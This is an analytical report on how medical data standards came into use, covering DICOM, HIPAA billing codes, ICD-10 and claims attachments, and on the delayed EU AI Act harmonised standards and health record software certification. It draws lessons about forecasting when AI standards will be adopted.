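The US military bought large digital archives before most hospitals did. Its first big project, MDIS, depended on one company's proprietary system. Diagnostic Imaging's *Will DIN-PACS also bolster private sector?* argued that MDIS, though expensive, had proved that doctors could work from screens instead of film, although many in the industry later played down the project's influence. For the next project, DIN-PACS, the military required bids based on DICOM and other common standards to avoid relying on a single proprietary system. Diagnostic Imaging reported that the military planned to equip all its hospitals and clinics within five years.

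The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) went into more detail. It was one of the first to connect commercial archives and scanners through DICOM, and had found that scanners often left out or wrongly encoded the information identifying the patient. In 1997 it drafted a list of the DICOM services and data it wanted from every scanner. The final version, issued in July 1998, was to apply to all scanners its hospitals bought on or after 17 July 1999.

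Many manufacturers protested that they could not meet the deadline. In a VA poll described in Diagnostic Imaging's *VA pushes vendors to support DICOM* (1999), they expected 66% of scanners but only 25% of nuclear medicine devices to support the patient worklist by July. Only 37% of manufacturers expected to support storage commitment by the following January. The VA and the military then relaxed some requirements to fit the manufacturers' schedules.

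The revision history in the Department of Veterans Affairs' *Joint VA / DoD DICOM Conformance Requirements for Digital Acquisition Modalities* (2024) lists storage commitment as optional in 2002 and again in 2020, and as required from January 2023, 25 years after the first draft. The VA was more successful with basic image storage and the worklist, which it made mandatory for new purchases. From 2001 the VA also required new types of scanner to pass a test with its own system before purchase, so it no longer had to rely on manufacturers' claims.

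### What the small number of manufacturers explains

Compliance with DICOM is voluntary, so the VA's 1999 deadline is the nearest thing to a binding date. The other intervals, listed below, are all counted from 1983.

| Step | Year | Years from start |
|---|---|---|
| First version published | 1985 | 2 |
| First products beyond prototypes | 1990 | 7 |
| Networked version approved | 1993 | 10 |
| More than 40 companies in a joint demonstration | 1995 | 12 |
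| Digital archives in half of US hospitals | about 2006 | 23 |

The last date is an estimate from surveys. AuntMinnie (2010) reported that 8.5% of American hospitals had a digital archive in 2000 and 76% in 2008. Diagnostic Imaging reported that at least a third had a radiology archive in 2004 and early 2005. The surveys are not fully comparable, because the 2008 figure includes hospitals that archived only one kind of image.

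Archive ownership is also an imperfect measure of DICOM use, since a hospital without an archive could still use DICOM to connect a scanner to a workstation. Clunie estimates that archives and DICOM had become ubiquitous in radiology by roughly 2000 to 2005. That is too early for archives in American hospitals, but may be about right for connections between new machines. A fair estimate is therefore that DICOM came into routine use 17 to 23 years after work on it began, compared with about ten years for HL7 version 2.

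Having only a few manufacturers probably sped up DICOM's adoption in the two years after the 1993 vote, but it cannot explain why version 3 succeeded, because the manufacturers' association had also backed versions 1 and 2. Once a large manufacturer had decided to support DICOM, it could build it into new scanners for every market. Japanese companies, for example, were considering DICOM because of their sales in Europe and North America rather than at home, according to a network supplier quoted in Diagnostic Imaging's *OEM shift to DICOM begins with feelers between competitors*. FHIR likewise reached most hospitals through a few large developers, and a workable AI standard could spread the same way. But DICOM's manufacturers, though few, still took ten years to produce a workable version.

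It also did not make thousands of hospitals buy archives. Soon after the vote, most scanners in use could not use DICOM, and replacing them was expensive. *Factors influencing the adoption of digital imaging systems* (Langlotz, Pratt and colleagues, 1998) noted that recent studies had found no savings from archives for a large specialised department, although adoption was growing. Big hospitals adopted archives first. Diagnostic Imaging's *PACS market shows signs of shifting from large to midsize and small hospitals* reported that about 82% of hospitals with at least 500 beds had a radiology archive or would soon install one, while only 15% of rural hospitals had one. Hospitals had signed half of all contracts in 2003 and 2004, a decade after the standard was ready. AI companies replace their models much faster than hospitals replace scanners, so old equipment should cause less delay, but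 regulators may be as slow to equip themselves as hospitals were.

DICOM may have succeeded partly because of its subject. An image is easier to standardise than a patient's whole record, because a CT slice is a grid of numbers with a description of the patient and the machine. But this was just as true in 1985, so it does not explain why version 3 did better than the earlier versions. Network technology is the best explanation, and ANSI, the American national standards organisation, also credits the rapid development of network standards with making version 3 possible.

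Demand from buyers also helped DICOM spread. A hospital with scanners from several companies wanted one archive for all of them, but few hospitals would risk money on proprietary networks that might soon be obsolete. Many ultrasound manufacturers adopted an interim format for exchanging images on disk rather than wait for DICOM. By contrast, most suppliers of general hospital information systems were slow to join the IHE demonstrations, although radiologists' systems needed data from theirs.

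Eye care had the networked standard from the start but adopted it slowly. A DICOM working group began on eye images in 1998 and later covered the most common tests. More than two decades later, *Ocular Imaging Challenges, Current State, and a Path to Interoperability* reported that adoption was still incomplete and that some devices sold as DICOM-compliant did not provide the raw data needed for the most valuable uses. American regulators did not require DICOM for approval of these devices. Weaker pressure from buyers is a plausible reason for the delay, but the paper does not compare the number of manufacturers in the two fields, so market concentration could account for some of the difference.

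## Billing and diagnosis codes: when the law sets the date first

In 1996, Congress required standard electronic formats for medical billing and set how long the industry would have to adopt them. The government had not yet chosen any formats. By contrast, no law set a date for DICOM, and the federal deadline for FHIR came almost nine years after developers could first use it. The billing deadlines slipped repeatedly, but one late standard, the ICD-10 diagnosis codes, went into use nationwide on a single day in 2015 with very little trouble. Another late standard, for the documents that support a claim, will not be required until 2028.

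### Electronic claims

A hospital that treats an insured patient sends the insurer a claim listing the diagnosis, the treatment and the charge. In the 1990s the electronic formats for these claims varied and were often proprietary, so a hospital's software had to handle several. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), enacted in August 1996, required the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to adopt standards for nine kinds of exchange, including claims, payments and checks on a patient's insurance.

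HHS's *Administrative Simplification; Adoption of Standards for Health Care Claims Attachments Transactions* (2026) sets out the law's terms. Once HHS adopted a standard, insurers and any doctor or hospital that billed electronically had two years to comply, or three for small insurers. Insurers could not refuse a claim for using the standard format, and HHS could fine offenders.

HHS issued its first billing standards in August 2000, which set the compliance deadline in October 2002. Congress then gave an extra year to organisations that filed a compliance plan by 15 October 2002. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, administered the extension.

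The extra year was not enough. CMS's *Moving Toward Compliance* (2003), a presentation from that summer, warned that a significant number of organisations would not be ready. CMS could not move a date that Congress had set, so it relaxed enforcement. It would investigate only after a complaint, and an organisation could avoid a penalty by showing good-faith efforts to comply. According to the IHS, the federal health service for Native Americans, surveys showed that most providers were not ready, so Medicare kept accepting the old formats after 16 October 2003. HIPAA Regulatory Alert's *CMS implements contingency plan* (2003) reported that Medicare had set no end date and that the Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers were doing the same.

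The standard was legally binding from October 2003, but hospitals that kept sending claims in the old format were still paid. CMS had good reason to allow this, since a strict cut-off could have left hospitals without income. A forecaster still has two separate dates to consider, when the standard became law and when it was actually enforced.

The same thing happened in 2012 with Version 5010, an update to the billing formats. HHS's *Administrative Simplification* (2012) lists the causes. Software companies delivered late, the standard itself needed corrections, and insurers interpreted the same requirement differently and so rejected claims. Too few organisations had tested the whole path of a claim under realistic conditions. The deadline was 1 January, but HHS promised not to enforce it before the end of March, and later extended this grace period to the end of June.

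### ICD-10: two postponements

Every claim also needs a code for the patient's diagnosis. The codes come from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which the World Health Organization maintains and countries adapt for their own use. The organisation endorsed the tenth revision, ICD-10, in 1990, but American hospitals were still billing with the ninth in 2009. The newer codes are more detailed and can record, for example, which arm a patient has broken. In January 2009 HHS set 1 October 2013 as the date from which they would be required. That gave the industry nearly five years to switch (Health Imaging, *HHS extends ICD-10 transition timeline*).

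Everyone had to switch from ICD-9 to ICD-10 on the same day. A hospital could adopt HL7 version 2 or FHIR at its own pace, but if it sent an ICD-10 code to an insurer whose software accepted only ICD-9, the claim would come back unpaid.

HHS postponed the date to October 2014 for three reasons. The trouble with Version 5010 had held up preparations for ICD-10, other new laws were stretching doctors' resources, and surveys suggested that many organisations would be late. In a CMS survey, up to a quarter of providers expected to miss the 2013 deadline. CMS's *Latest News* reported that most respondents to a survey of about 600 organisations, apparently the same one, expected to be on time. The survey was weak evidence either way because it included only about 0.1% of physician practices. In a second survey, nearly half of 2,140 providers did not know when they would finish even the preliminary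 work of identifying the systems the change would affect.

HHS estimated that the year's delay would cost the industry $1 billion to $6.6 billion, mostly at large insurers and hospitals that had already committed staff and money. It also estimated that the delay would avoid $3.6 billion to nearly $8 billion of disruption. Without the delay, it expected that staff would have to process many claims by hand and that small practices would have to borrow money while they waited for payment. The hospitals' association, AHA (2012), supported the delay. American Medical News (2012) reported that physicians' groups thought one year did too little to address the cost. HHS had also considered skipping ICD-10 and waiting for ICD-11.

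Congress imposed the second delay on 1 April 2014, six months before the new deadline, when a broader Medicare law barred HHS from requiring ICD-10 before 1 October 2015. HHS's *Administrative Simplification* (2014) does not explain why Congress intervened, and it describes the industry as actively preparing. HHS chose the earliest date the law allowed, arguing that a longer delay would slow or even stop progress. It put the cost of this second year at $1.2 billion to $6.9 billion, with a best estimate of $4 billion, and gave no figure for avoided disruption.

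Changing the date late raises the cost of a delay, as the estimates for Medicare show. In 2012 HHS expected a year's delay to cost the programme $5 million to $10 million. By 2014 the estimate had risen to between $21 million and $32 million, because Medicare had already programmed its systems for the new codes and had to reconfigure them for another year of the old ones. The industry-wide figures are less solid. They are forecasts that rest largely on an assumption that a year's delay adds 10 to 30% to what large organisations had already spent or budgeted.

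### The switch in October 2015

Before the switch to ICD-10, Medicare let providers send test claims through its systems from submission to payment decision. *CMS Accepts 81 Percent of ICD-10 Test Claims*, from the medical coders' professional body AAPC, reports that in early 2015 about 3% of test claims failed because of invalid ICD-10 codes, another 3% because of invalid ICD-9 codes, and 13% because of unrelated errors such as a wrong provider number. CMS also learned from the test that some providers did not know when they could start using the new codes, and was able to clarify this. In the last test, in July, about 2% of claims failed because of invalid ICD-10 codes, according to the family doctors' academy, AAFP (2015).

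The real switch went better than the tests. CMS's *ICD-10 Transition Moves Forward* (2015) covers Medicare claims from 1 to 27 October:

| Measure | October 2015 | Usual level |
|---|---|---|
| Claims submitted per day | 4.6 million | 4.6 million |
| Rejected as incomplete or invalid | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Rejected for invalid ICD-10 codes | 0.09% | 0.17% (estimated from tests) |
| Processed but denied payment | 10.1% | 10% |

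At that rate, Medicare was rejecting about 4,100 of 4.6 million claims a day because of invalid new codes. However, the figures cover less than a month, and a claim normally took 43 days from submission to payment, according to AHA's *CMS says claims are processing normally under ICD-10* (2015). The figures also don't show that doctors chose the right codes. Diabetes Health's *CMS States Only 10% of Medicare ICD-10 Claims Rejected* (2015) reports that Medicare had promised not to reject a claim whose code came from the correct family, so a claim for a broken arm could be accepted even if the code specified the wrong arm.

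ICD-10 came into routine use almost immediately once the legal requirement took effect, while FHIR and DICOM took years to get from availability to routine use. The requirement took effect 25 years after the WHO endorsed ICD-10, and six years and eight months after the American rule was issued. Hospitals probably switched so quickly because they could not get paid without a valid code. An AI regulator would have similar leverage only if companies regularly needed something from it, such as permission to keep selling a model.

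### Claim attachments: thirty years to a rule

Insurers sometimes want supporting documents before they pay a claim, such as a surgeon's notes on an operation. These documents are called attachments, and hospitals still often send them by fax or post. HIPAA called for an attachment standard in 1996, along with standards for the other exchanges.

HHS first proposed a standard for claims attachments, the documents that support a medical bill, in September 2005, with separate specifications for six areas, including ambulance services and laboratory results. Commenters persuaded HHS that the standards were technically immature and that the industry was not ready to exchange clinical data electronically, so it dropped the plan. In 2010 Congress ordered HHS to adopt a standard by January 2014 that would take effect by January 2016. HHS missed both dates. Its advisory committee on health data thought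 in March 2012 that it was too early to recommend anything, but by July 2016 the committee reported unanimous testimony that the industry was eager for the standards and advised that they were ready. HHS made its second proposal in December 2022.

The final rule came out on 24 March 2026. *CMS Administrative Simplification* (2026), by the health information managers' association AHIMA, reports that the rule took effect on 26 May 2026 and sets a compliance date of 26 May 2028. In December 2026 the standard is law, but nobody has to use it for another year and a half. By then almost 32 years will have passed since HIPAA became law.

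Under the rule, an insurer sends an electronic request for a particular document, and the hospital returns it in C-CDA, the format American providers already use for patient summaries. A machine-readable header identifies the patient, the provider and the type of document. The body can be coded data or a scanned page, so a hospital can comply without turning old notes into structured data. HHS expects the change to cost $478 million a year and save $782 million.

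HHS had also proposed a standard for attachments to prior authorisation, the approval that some insurers require before treatment. It dropped this standard partly because a separate federal rule now requires many insurers to handle these requests through FHIR. Another reason was that few organisations used the existing electronic standard for prior authorisation, although HIPAA rules had long required it for electronic requests. Commenters blamed inconsistent procedures across organisations and a lack of agreement on what data a request should contain. A legal requirement is also much weaker when people can easily avoid the situation in which it applies. Doctors could get prior authorisation by phone or fax without using the standard, whereas nobody could get a Medicare claim paid without a diagnosis code.

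That makes attachments a doubtful candidate for routine use in 2028. The rule covers only electronic exchanges, so a hospital that prefers its fax machine may be able to keep it. The record of earlier deadlines is not encouraging either:

| Requirement | Original date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| First electronic billing standards | October 2002 | One-year extension, then lenient enforcement |
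| Version 5010 | January 2012 | Six months without enforcement |
| ICD-10 | October 2013 | Two one-year postponements |

In 2021 CMS again delayed enforcement, this time of a requirement that insurers exchange patient data with each other. HHS has neither promised nor ruled out leniency for attachments. Some commenters asked it to require milestones and testing before the deadline. HHS encouraged early testing and said its own support would depend on resources. Given this record, six months to two years of leniency after May 2028 is more likely than strict enforcement from the first day.

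### Who gains from a delay

Suppose two hospitals each need to spend $1 million on new codes. The first finishes on time, and the second hasn't started when the government postpones the deadline by a year. If the delay adds 10 to 30% to the first hospital's costs, as HHS assumed, it must spend another $100,000 to $300,000 to keep its staff trained and its systems tested. The second can use its $1 million for something else for another year. If both expect a further delay, the first hospital will conclude that it should have waited.

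HHS's 2014 analysis found a similar pattern. Large insurers and hospitals, which were furthest along, would bear most of the cost of the delay, while small practices would be helped more than hurt. There is less evidence that organisations deliberately waited for the next postponement. In a June 2014 survey of medical coders, only 13% said they were ready for that October's deadline. But Congress had already cancelled it, so some may have stopped preparing.

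The attachments case suggests that waiting for a rule can also hold back voluntary adoption. HHS cites a 2019 report by the industry group CAQH CORE, which found that health care was still waiting for an official standard and that insurers, providers and software companies lacked the direction to agree on even a few electronic methods. Companies might likewise delay agreeing on an AI incident form if they expect a government to require a different one later.

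Supporters of the delays argued that they prevented harm. KFF Health News' *HHS Makes Official A One-Year Delay For ICD-10* reported that doctors' groups had warned the new codes could cost a practice tens of thousands of dollars and interfere with its move to electronic records. A small practice that goes unpaid for two months may have to borrow or close, which also hurts its patients. HHS's estimates support the first delay, with midpoints of about $5.8 billion for the disruption avoided and $3.8 billion for the cost of delaying. However, the ranges overlap, and HHS produced them to justify its own decision.

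The smooth switch in 2015 may have depended on the delays. Early that year, about 3% of test claims were still rejected for invalid ICD-10 codes, more than 30 times the rate in October. At Medicare's volume, that would have meant about 138,000 rejected claims a day. But test claims are a poor guide to real ones, and providers would have had more reason to test earlier if the deadline had stayed in 2014.

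The first ICD-10 delay was probably justified, because the industry had just run into trouble by switching to Version 5010 without enough testing. The second is harder to defend because it came six months before the deadline, when Medicare and most large insurers had already done the expensive work. HHS was right to drop an immature standard for attachments in 2005, but its ten-year delay after its advisers called the standards ready is much harder to justify. Like the first ICD-10 delay, the EU's postponement of its AI Act deadlines gives an unready industry more time, and its value will likewise depend on whether companies use that time to test.

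## The European standards for the AI Act

Like the US Congress with electronic claims, the EU wrote deadlines into law before the standards they relied on existed. Under the original AI Act, the duties for many high-risk AI systems would have begun in August 2026. The European Commission asked for supporting standards in May 2023, and the first gained legal effect in October 2026, nearly three years and five months later. That standard covers how a company organises its work. The standards for testing AI systems are still in development.

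### What the standards are meant to settle

The Act can classify an AI system as high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including hiring, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Annex I lists product safety laws, such as the one for medical devices. An AI safety component in a product covered by these laws is high-risk if the product needs an outside assessment.

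Companies that provide high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep logs and make human oversight possible. Their systems must also be appropriately accurate, but the Act sets no figure. A company selling software that ranks job applicants therefore has to decide which errors to count, whose applications to test on and how many errors are acceptable. Harmonised standards are supposed to specify these things.

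According to the European Commission's published answers to common questions, a system that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the Act, so an authority that doubts the system has to prove that it breaks the law. Each standard will have an annex matching its clauses to the Act's requirements, so a company can see which duties this presumption of conformity covers.

CEN and CENELEC draft the standards in JTC 21, a joint committee on AI that they set up in June 2021. Experts join it through their national standards bodies. In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Smith describes hundreds of experts from 35 countries and calls the committee structure the largest anyone in the field has seen. Commission officials attend the meetings and comment on drafts but do not write them. Once CEN and CENELEC finish a standard, the Commission reviews it before a reference to it appears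 in the Official Journal.

### Two missed deadlines

The Commission requested the standards on 22 May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. The request covered ten areas: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment (the procedure for checking that a system meets the legal requirements). The Act did not appear in the Official Journal until July 2024, so the committee spent almost 14 months drafting for a law that could still change.

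In September 2024 CEN and CENELEC told the Commission about significant delays. By April 2025 they expected to finish in 2026, according to Kroet's *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed*. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) nevertheless set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks later, which JTC 21 also missed.

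These deadlines were poor forecasts, but the committee's own estimate was more accurate. In the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act*, a September 2025 presentation, JTC 21's secretariat projected that the first standards would arrive in the second half of 2026, and one did.

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed on exceptional measures to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two main changes. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a draft passed its public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC would publish it without the usual formal vote, and JTC 21 would deal with any comments from the enquiry in the next version.

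### The first standard, and the drafts behind it

EN 18286 sets requirements for a quality management system, the written procedures and responsibilities through which a company controls its work. It applies to providers of AI systems in any sector. The Commission had already judged ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, unsuitable because its aims and its concept of risk differ from the Act's. For example, a company using the ISO standard can treat a lawsuit from a rejected job applicant as a risk to its business, while the Act addresses the harm to the applicant.

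Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives the dates of the standard's adoption and of its reference in the Official Journal.

| Date | Step | Months since request |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2023 | Commission requests standards | 0 |
| April 2025 | First deadline | 23 |
| 31 August 2025 | Second deadline | 27 |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt EN 18286 | 38 |
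| 14 October 2026 | Official Journal publishes the reference | 41 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for the uses in Annex III | 54 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for the products in Annex I | 62 |

The first reference came three years, four months and 22 days after the request. About three months of that came after CEN and CENELEC had adopted the text. JTC 21 was founded almost two years before the request, so the time from its founding to the first reference was about five years and four months.

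The other standards are less advanced. The table below combines a July 2026 list from Luxembourg's standards office (Portail Qualité, *AI Act and Standardization*, 2026) with the catalogue entries for two drafts. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft.

| Number | Subject | Latest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Referenced in the Official Journal, October 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Sent to public enquiry, May 2026 |
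| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft in circulation, July 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18281 | Accuracy of computer vision | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Datasets | In development, July 2026 |
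| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | In development, July 2026 |

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing on the law's timetable, still listed every standard except EN 18286 as in development on 21 October 2026. A second reference is unlikely by early December, because EN 18286 took three months to complete the last step alone.

The target of late 2026 also looks too early for most of the drafts. CEN and CENELEC were about to open the enquiry on EN 18286 when they announced the October 2025 measures, which means the standard took eight or nine months from enquiry to adoption. At the same pace, the logging draft would be ready in January or February 2027. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission will probably have to renew it again for the slowest drafts.

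The plans for accuracy and robustness, the areas closest to testing, seem the least settled. An earlier list from Portail Qualité included a general draft on both, as the second part of prEN 18229. By July 2026 that number was used for transparency, and the only accuracy draft among the main European projects was for computer vision. Those were only some of the 35 projects JTC 21 had in development. The committee can also adopt international standards, and ISO and IEC are working on tests for language systems and for classification. But a company that wants a European standard for measuring the accuracy of its hiring software does not yet have a final one to follow.

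### New dates for the high-risk duties

The EU postponed the duties through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of them were due to begin. The duties for Annex III uses moved back 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for Annex I products moved back a year, to 2 August 2028. The EU attributes the delay to late standards, late guidance and the slow creation of national enforcement authorities, so timely standards alone might not have prevented it.

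Congress's second delay of ICD-10 came six months before the deadline. The EU's delay came only six days before, but companies had some warning, since the EU's data protection authorities had already given their opinion on the proposal in January 2026. Companies that took the proposal seriously could slow their preparations, but cautious ones had to continue until July.

The new dates are fixed, so the duties will begin even if the standards are late again. But if a company lawfully sells one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements unless it significantly changes the design. A company that launches its hiring software in November 2027 would therefore have a reason to leave the design alone. This exemption should matter less for products that need frequent updates, but for AI built into long-lived equipment it could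 delay routine use of the standards by several years.

The regulation's recitals also call on the Commission to request further standards for companies that must comply with both the AI Act and another product law. These are supposed to build on the AI Act's own harmonised standards, most of which don't exist yet. A maker of AI for medical devices may therefore wait longer for a complete set of standards than a maker of hiring software, although its duties also begin eight months later.

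### Why the standards are late

JTC 21's secretariat told the Council that the standards were technically complex and the first of their kind. Smith similarly writes that the Commission wants standards in areas with no existing state of the art. HL7 and the DICOM committee mostly wrote down and improved methods that some hospitals or manufacturers already used. For some AI requirements, JTC 21 has to develop the method and agree on it at the same time.

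Agreement is also slow because so many people take part. Each expert can submit comments that the others have to resolve, so having more experts may have slowed the work. The committee's secretariat reported that many members were new to drafting standards, and Smith adds that the standards bodies had limited resources.

The drafts also undergo legal review. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *James Elliott* that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the European Commission must monitor their development closely. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every AI draft against a checklist that required, among other things, reproducible tests that could show compliance objectively. Replying to a later inquiry by the European Ombudsman, the Commission said the officials had found problems with the standards' level of detail, scope and fit with one another. The review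 meant more work for the committee, but the Commission would otherwise have found the same faults after publication and refused to reference the standards.

The EU has waited just as long for standards on familiar subjects, so the novelty of AI cannot fully explain the delay. Smith notes that the revision of a European cement standard has taken more than ten years. Harmonised standards for some cybersecurity duties on radio equipment were also late, so until 2025 most manufacturers were planning for expensive outside assessments.

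Much of the delay to EN 18286 came from the short deadline. The Commission allowed 23 months for ten areas of new work, although a single ISO standard usually takes up to 36 months. EN 18286 took 38 months, so it was more than 14 months late even though its development time was almost normal. The other drafts have now taken more than 42 months, and complexity and disagreement are more convincing explanations for their delay.

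### Speed against consensus

Supporters of the faster procedure can point to the problems of having no standard. Smith describes compliance without one as more complex and costly. National authorities may also interpret the same duty differently, and one might accept a test of hiring software that another rejects.

The main objection is that these standards have legal effects although no parliament votes on them. Their legitimacy depends heavily on broad participation and consensus, and the October 2025 measures reduce both. A small group writes the text, and the working groups see it "for information and final comments". For example, a consumer organisation might notice during the enquiry that a draft on bias has no test for people with disabilities. If the national bodies still approved the draft, CEN and CENELEC could publish it unchanged and leave the gap for the next version. Until then,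 companies could rely on the incomplete standard if the Commission had accepted it.

CEN and CENELEC call the measures exceptional and temporary. They stress that the enquiry remains open to all national members and stakeholders, and that they consulted the organisations representing consumers, workers, small businesses and environmental interests. The Commission's review is a further safeguard.

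The argument for haste still has some force, but it weakened when the duties were postponed from August 2026. A standard published in February 2027 might get its reference in May, which would leave companies about seven months to adjust before the first duties begin. Those months are valuable, since American hospitals and insurers ran into trouble with Version 5010 partly because too few had tested it properly. Skipping the vote seems reasonable for drafts that receive only minor comments. If a serious gap emerges during the enquiry, a few more months of work would be better than giving a faulty standard legal effect.

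### The Ombudswoman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in EU politics, complained in July 2025 to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It argued that large technology companies dominated the work on AI standards. It wanted the Commission to make sure that the public could see the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients, and the committee's minutes and working documents.

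The Commission replied that standardisation is a private activity and that drafts have no legal effect until their references appear in the Official Journal. It said that publishing the working documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. It also considered it reasonable for industry to play a central role, because companies have the technical knowledge and are the main users of the standards.

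The Commission had no official figures on who takes part. It cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. This is weak evidence against the complaint, because the "independent" category could include consultants who work for technology companies, and outsiders cannot check this without knowing their clients. Even on the committee's internal platform, the Commission could see only which national body had appointed each expert.

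There is better evidence that other interests have some influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, chairs the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European consumer organisation ANEC has experts in all the working groups. The EU helps to pay for this by giving ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year for its standards work in all fields. The environmental organisation ECOS, by contrast, mostly just follows the AI work.

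Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that she found no maladministration. She thought the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that its review of finished standards was meaningful, but she encouraged it to press these bodies for more transparency and made several suggestions. Her office announced this two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*.

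Speed is a poor reason to keep experts' affiliations secret. Publishing a list of their employers and clients would hardly affect the drafting, and it would let outsiders judge whether a small drafting group was balanced. Publishing minutes, by contrast, could make experts more cautious in meetings and slow down agreement.

### From a management standard to technical tests

EN 18286 mainly supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers to have written procedures for matters such as testing, data management and incident reporting. An auditor can check whether a company has these procedures and follows them, but this does not make test results comparable.

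For example, two companies might sell software that ranks job applicants. Both have a written test procedure, a responsible manager and complete records. One tests its software on 200 applications and the other on 20,000, and each finds an error rate of 5%. The margin of error is about 3 percentage points for the first company and 0.3 for the second. Both could have a sound management system, yet a regulator would learn much less from the first result. A technical standard would have to specify the sample size, how applicants are chosen and what counts as an error.

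Test standards will probably take longer than the 41 months EN 18286 took. EN 18286 was the fastest of the standards in the Commission's request, and standards bodies were already familiar with quality management. Test standards need agreement on methods and sometimes on acceptable results, which can determine whether a company may sell its product. But JTC 21 is working on its drafts in parallel, so a second or third standard could follow within months. One completed standard is weak evidence of how long the gaps between them will be.

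Work on standards for general-purpose AI models has not formally begun. The European Parliament's briefing reports that by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. The Commission pointed companies to its Code of Practice instead. If it requested standards in January 2027 and the work took as long as it did for EN 18286, the first reference would appear around the middle of 2030. Companies have had to evaluate the most capable of these models with standardised protocols since August 2025.

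## Evaluation: testing health record software and testing AI models

American officials began certifying health record software in 2010, a year after Congress agreed to pay hospitals and doctors for using it. They could start quickly because federal rules listed the functions to test for. AI testers have no such list. By late 2026 standards bodies and governments had published some guidance on how to run a test, but had not agreed on which tests to use or what result is good enough.

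### Certifying health record software

Hospitals and doctors could earn the HITECH Act's incentive payments only if they used certified software. To get a certificate, a supplier had to attest that its product met the government's criteria, and the product had to pass tests by an accredited independent body, according to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million*.

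ONC ran the programme, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, helped write the first test procedures, which were public. A procedure typically supplied invented patient data and listed what the tester should enter and what the software had to do. To test a drug interaction warning, for example, a tester might enter a patient who takes a blood thinner, prescribe aspirin and see whether a warning appeared. A product passed or failed each criterion and received no overall score.

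At first, a single authorisation covered both testing and certifying. From late 2012, laboratories needed accreditation to test, and the bodies that issued certificates needed a separate accreditation, although one company could hold both.

A person following a script can overlook something or judge a borderline result generously. For the FHIR interface in its 2020 rule, ONC provided Inferno, an open-source program that automates the checks. Inferno connects to a server as an app would, requests the records of test patients and checks whether the responses follow the American FHIR profile. Every laboratory can run the same checks, and developers can run them for free before the official test.

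Inferno mainly checks the form of the data, so Spronk's miscoded glucose result could pass. The developer also supplies the test patients, so a pass shows that the server can send complete records, but not that a hospital's real records are complete.

### Sixteen drug codes

eClinicalWorks was one of the country's largest suppliers of health record software. According to the government, its software did not meet a criterion on standard drug codes, which called for the ability to retrieve any code from a complete database. The certification test needed only 16 codes, and the company typed those 16 directly into the software. It could then answer everything in that part of the test. A doctor who prescribed a seventeenth drug might get no standard code, and another computer might not recognise the prescription.

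A less predictable test would probably have exposed this. If the full database held 10,000 drugs, a tester choosing one at random would pick one of the 16 only 0.16% of the time.

The government also alleged that the software's audit log did not accurately record what users did, and that it sometimes failed to record imaging orders or check for drug interactions. Doctors and hospitals had claimed federal payments for using a product that should not have been certified, and the government held the company responsible for those false claims.

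The American Hospital Association (2017) reported that the Department of Justice announced a $155 million settlement on 31 May 2017. The company and three of its founders were jointly liable for nearly all of it, while a developer had to pay $50,000 and two project managers $15,000 each. The settlement also covered claims that the company had paid customers kickbacks to promote its product. No court ruled on whether any of the allegations were true.

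A whistleblower, not a laboratory, started the case. Brendan Delaney, a software technician who had worked for New York City, filed the lawsuit in 2015 and received about $30 million of the settlement. For five years after the settlement, eClinicalWorks had to hire an outside organisation to review its software quality controls and report every six months. It also had to tell customers promptly about safety problems, give them updated versions for free and let them move their data to a competitor without penalty.

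*DOJ Announces Novel FCA Settlement with Leading Electronic Health Record Provider eClinicalWorks* (Ropes & Gray, 2017) took the case as a sign that the government would watch health record software more closely. A rule of October 2016, issued before the lawsuit became public, had already let ONC review certified products itself and supervise the laboratories directly. But in September 2017, less than four months after the settlement, ONC reduced the burden on developers by letting them declare their own compliance for more than half of the certification programme's test procedures.

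The 2020 rule then introduced real-world testing. Developers had to publish annual plans for checking that their software worked where customers used it, and later publish the results. Congress had called for this change in the Cures Act of December 2016, before the settlement, but it addresses the same weakness, since a developer can't predict every drug that a working clinic will prescribe. Developers chose their own measures, so the results were hard to compare.

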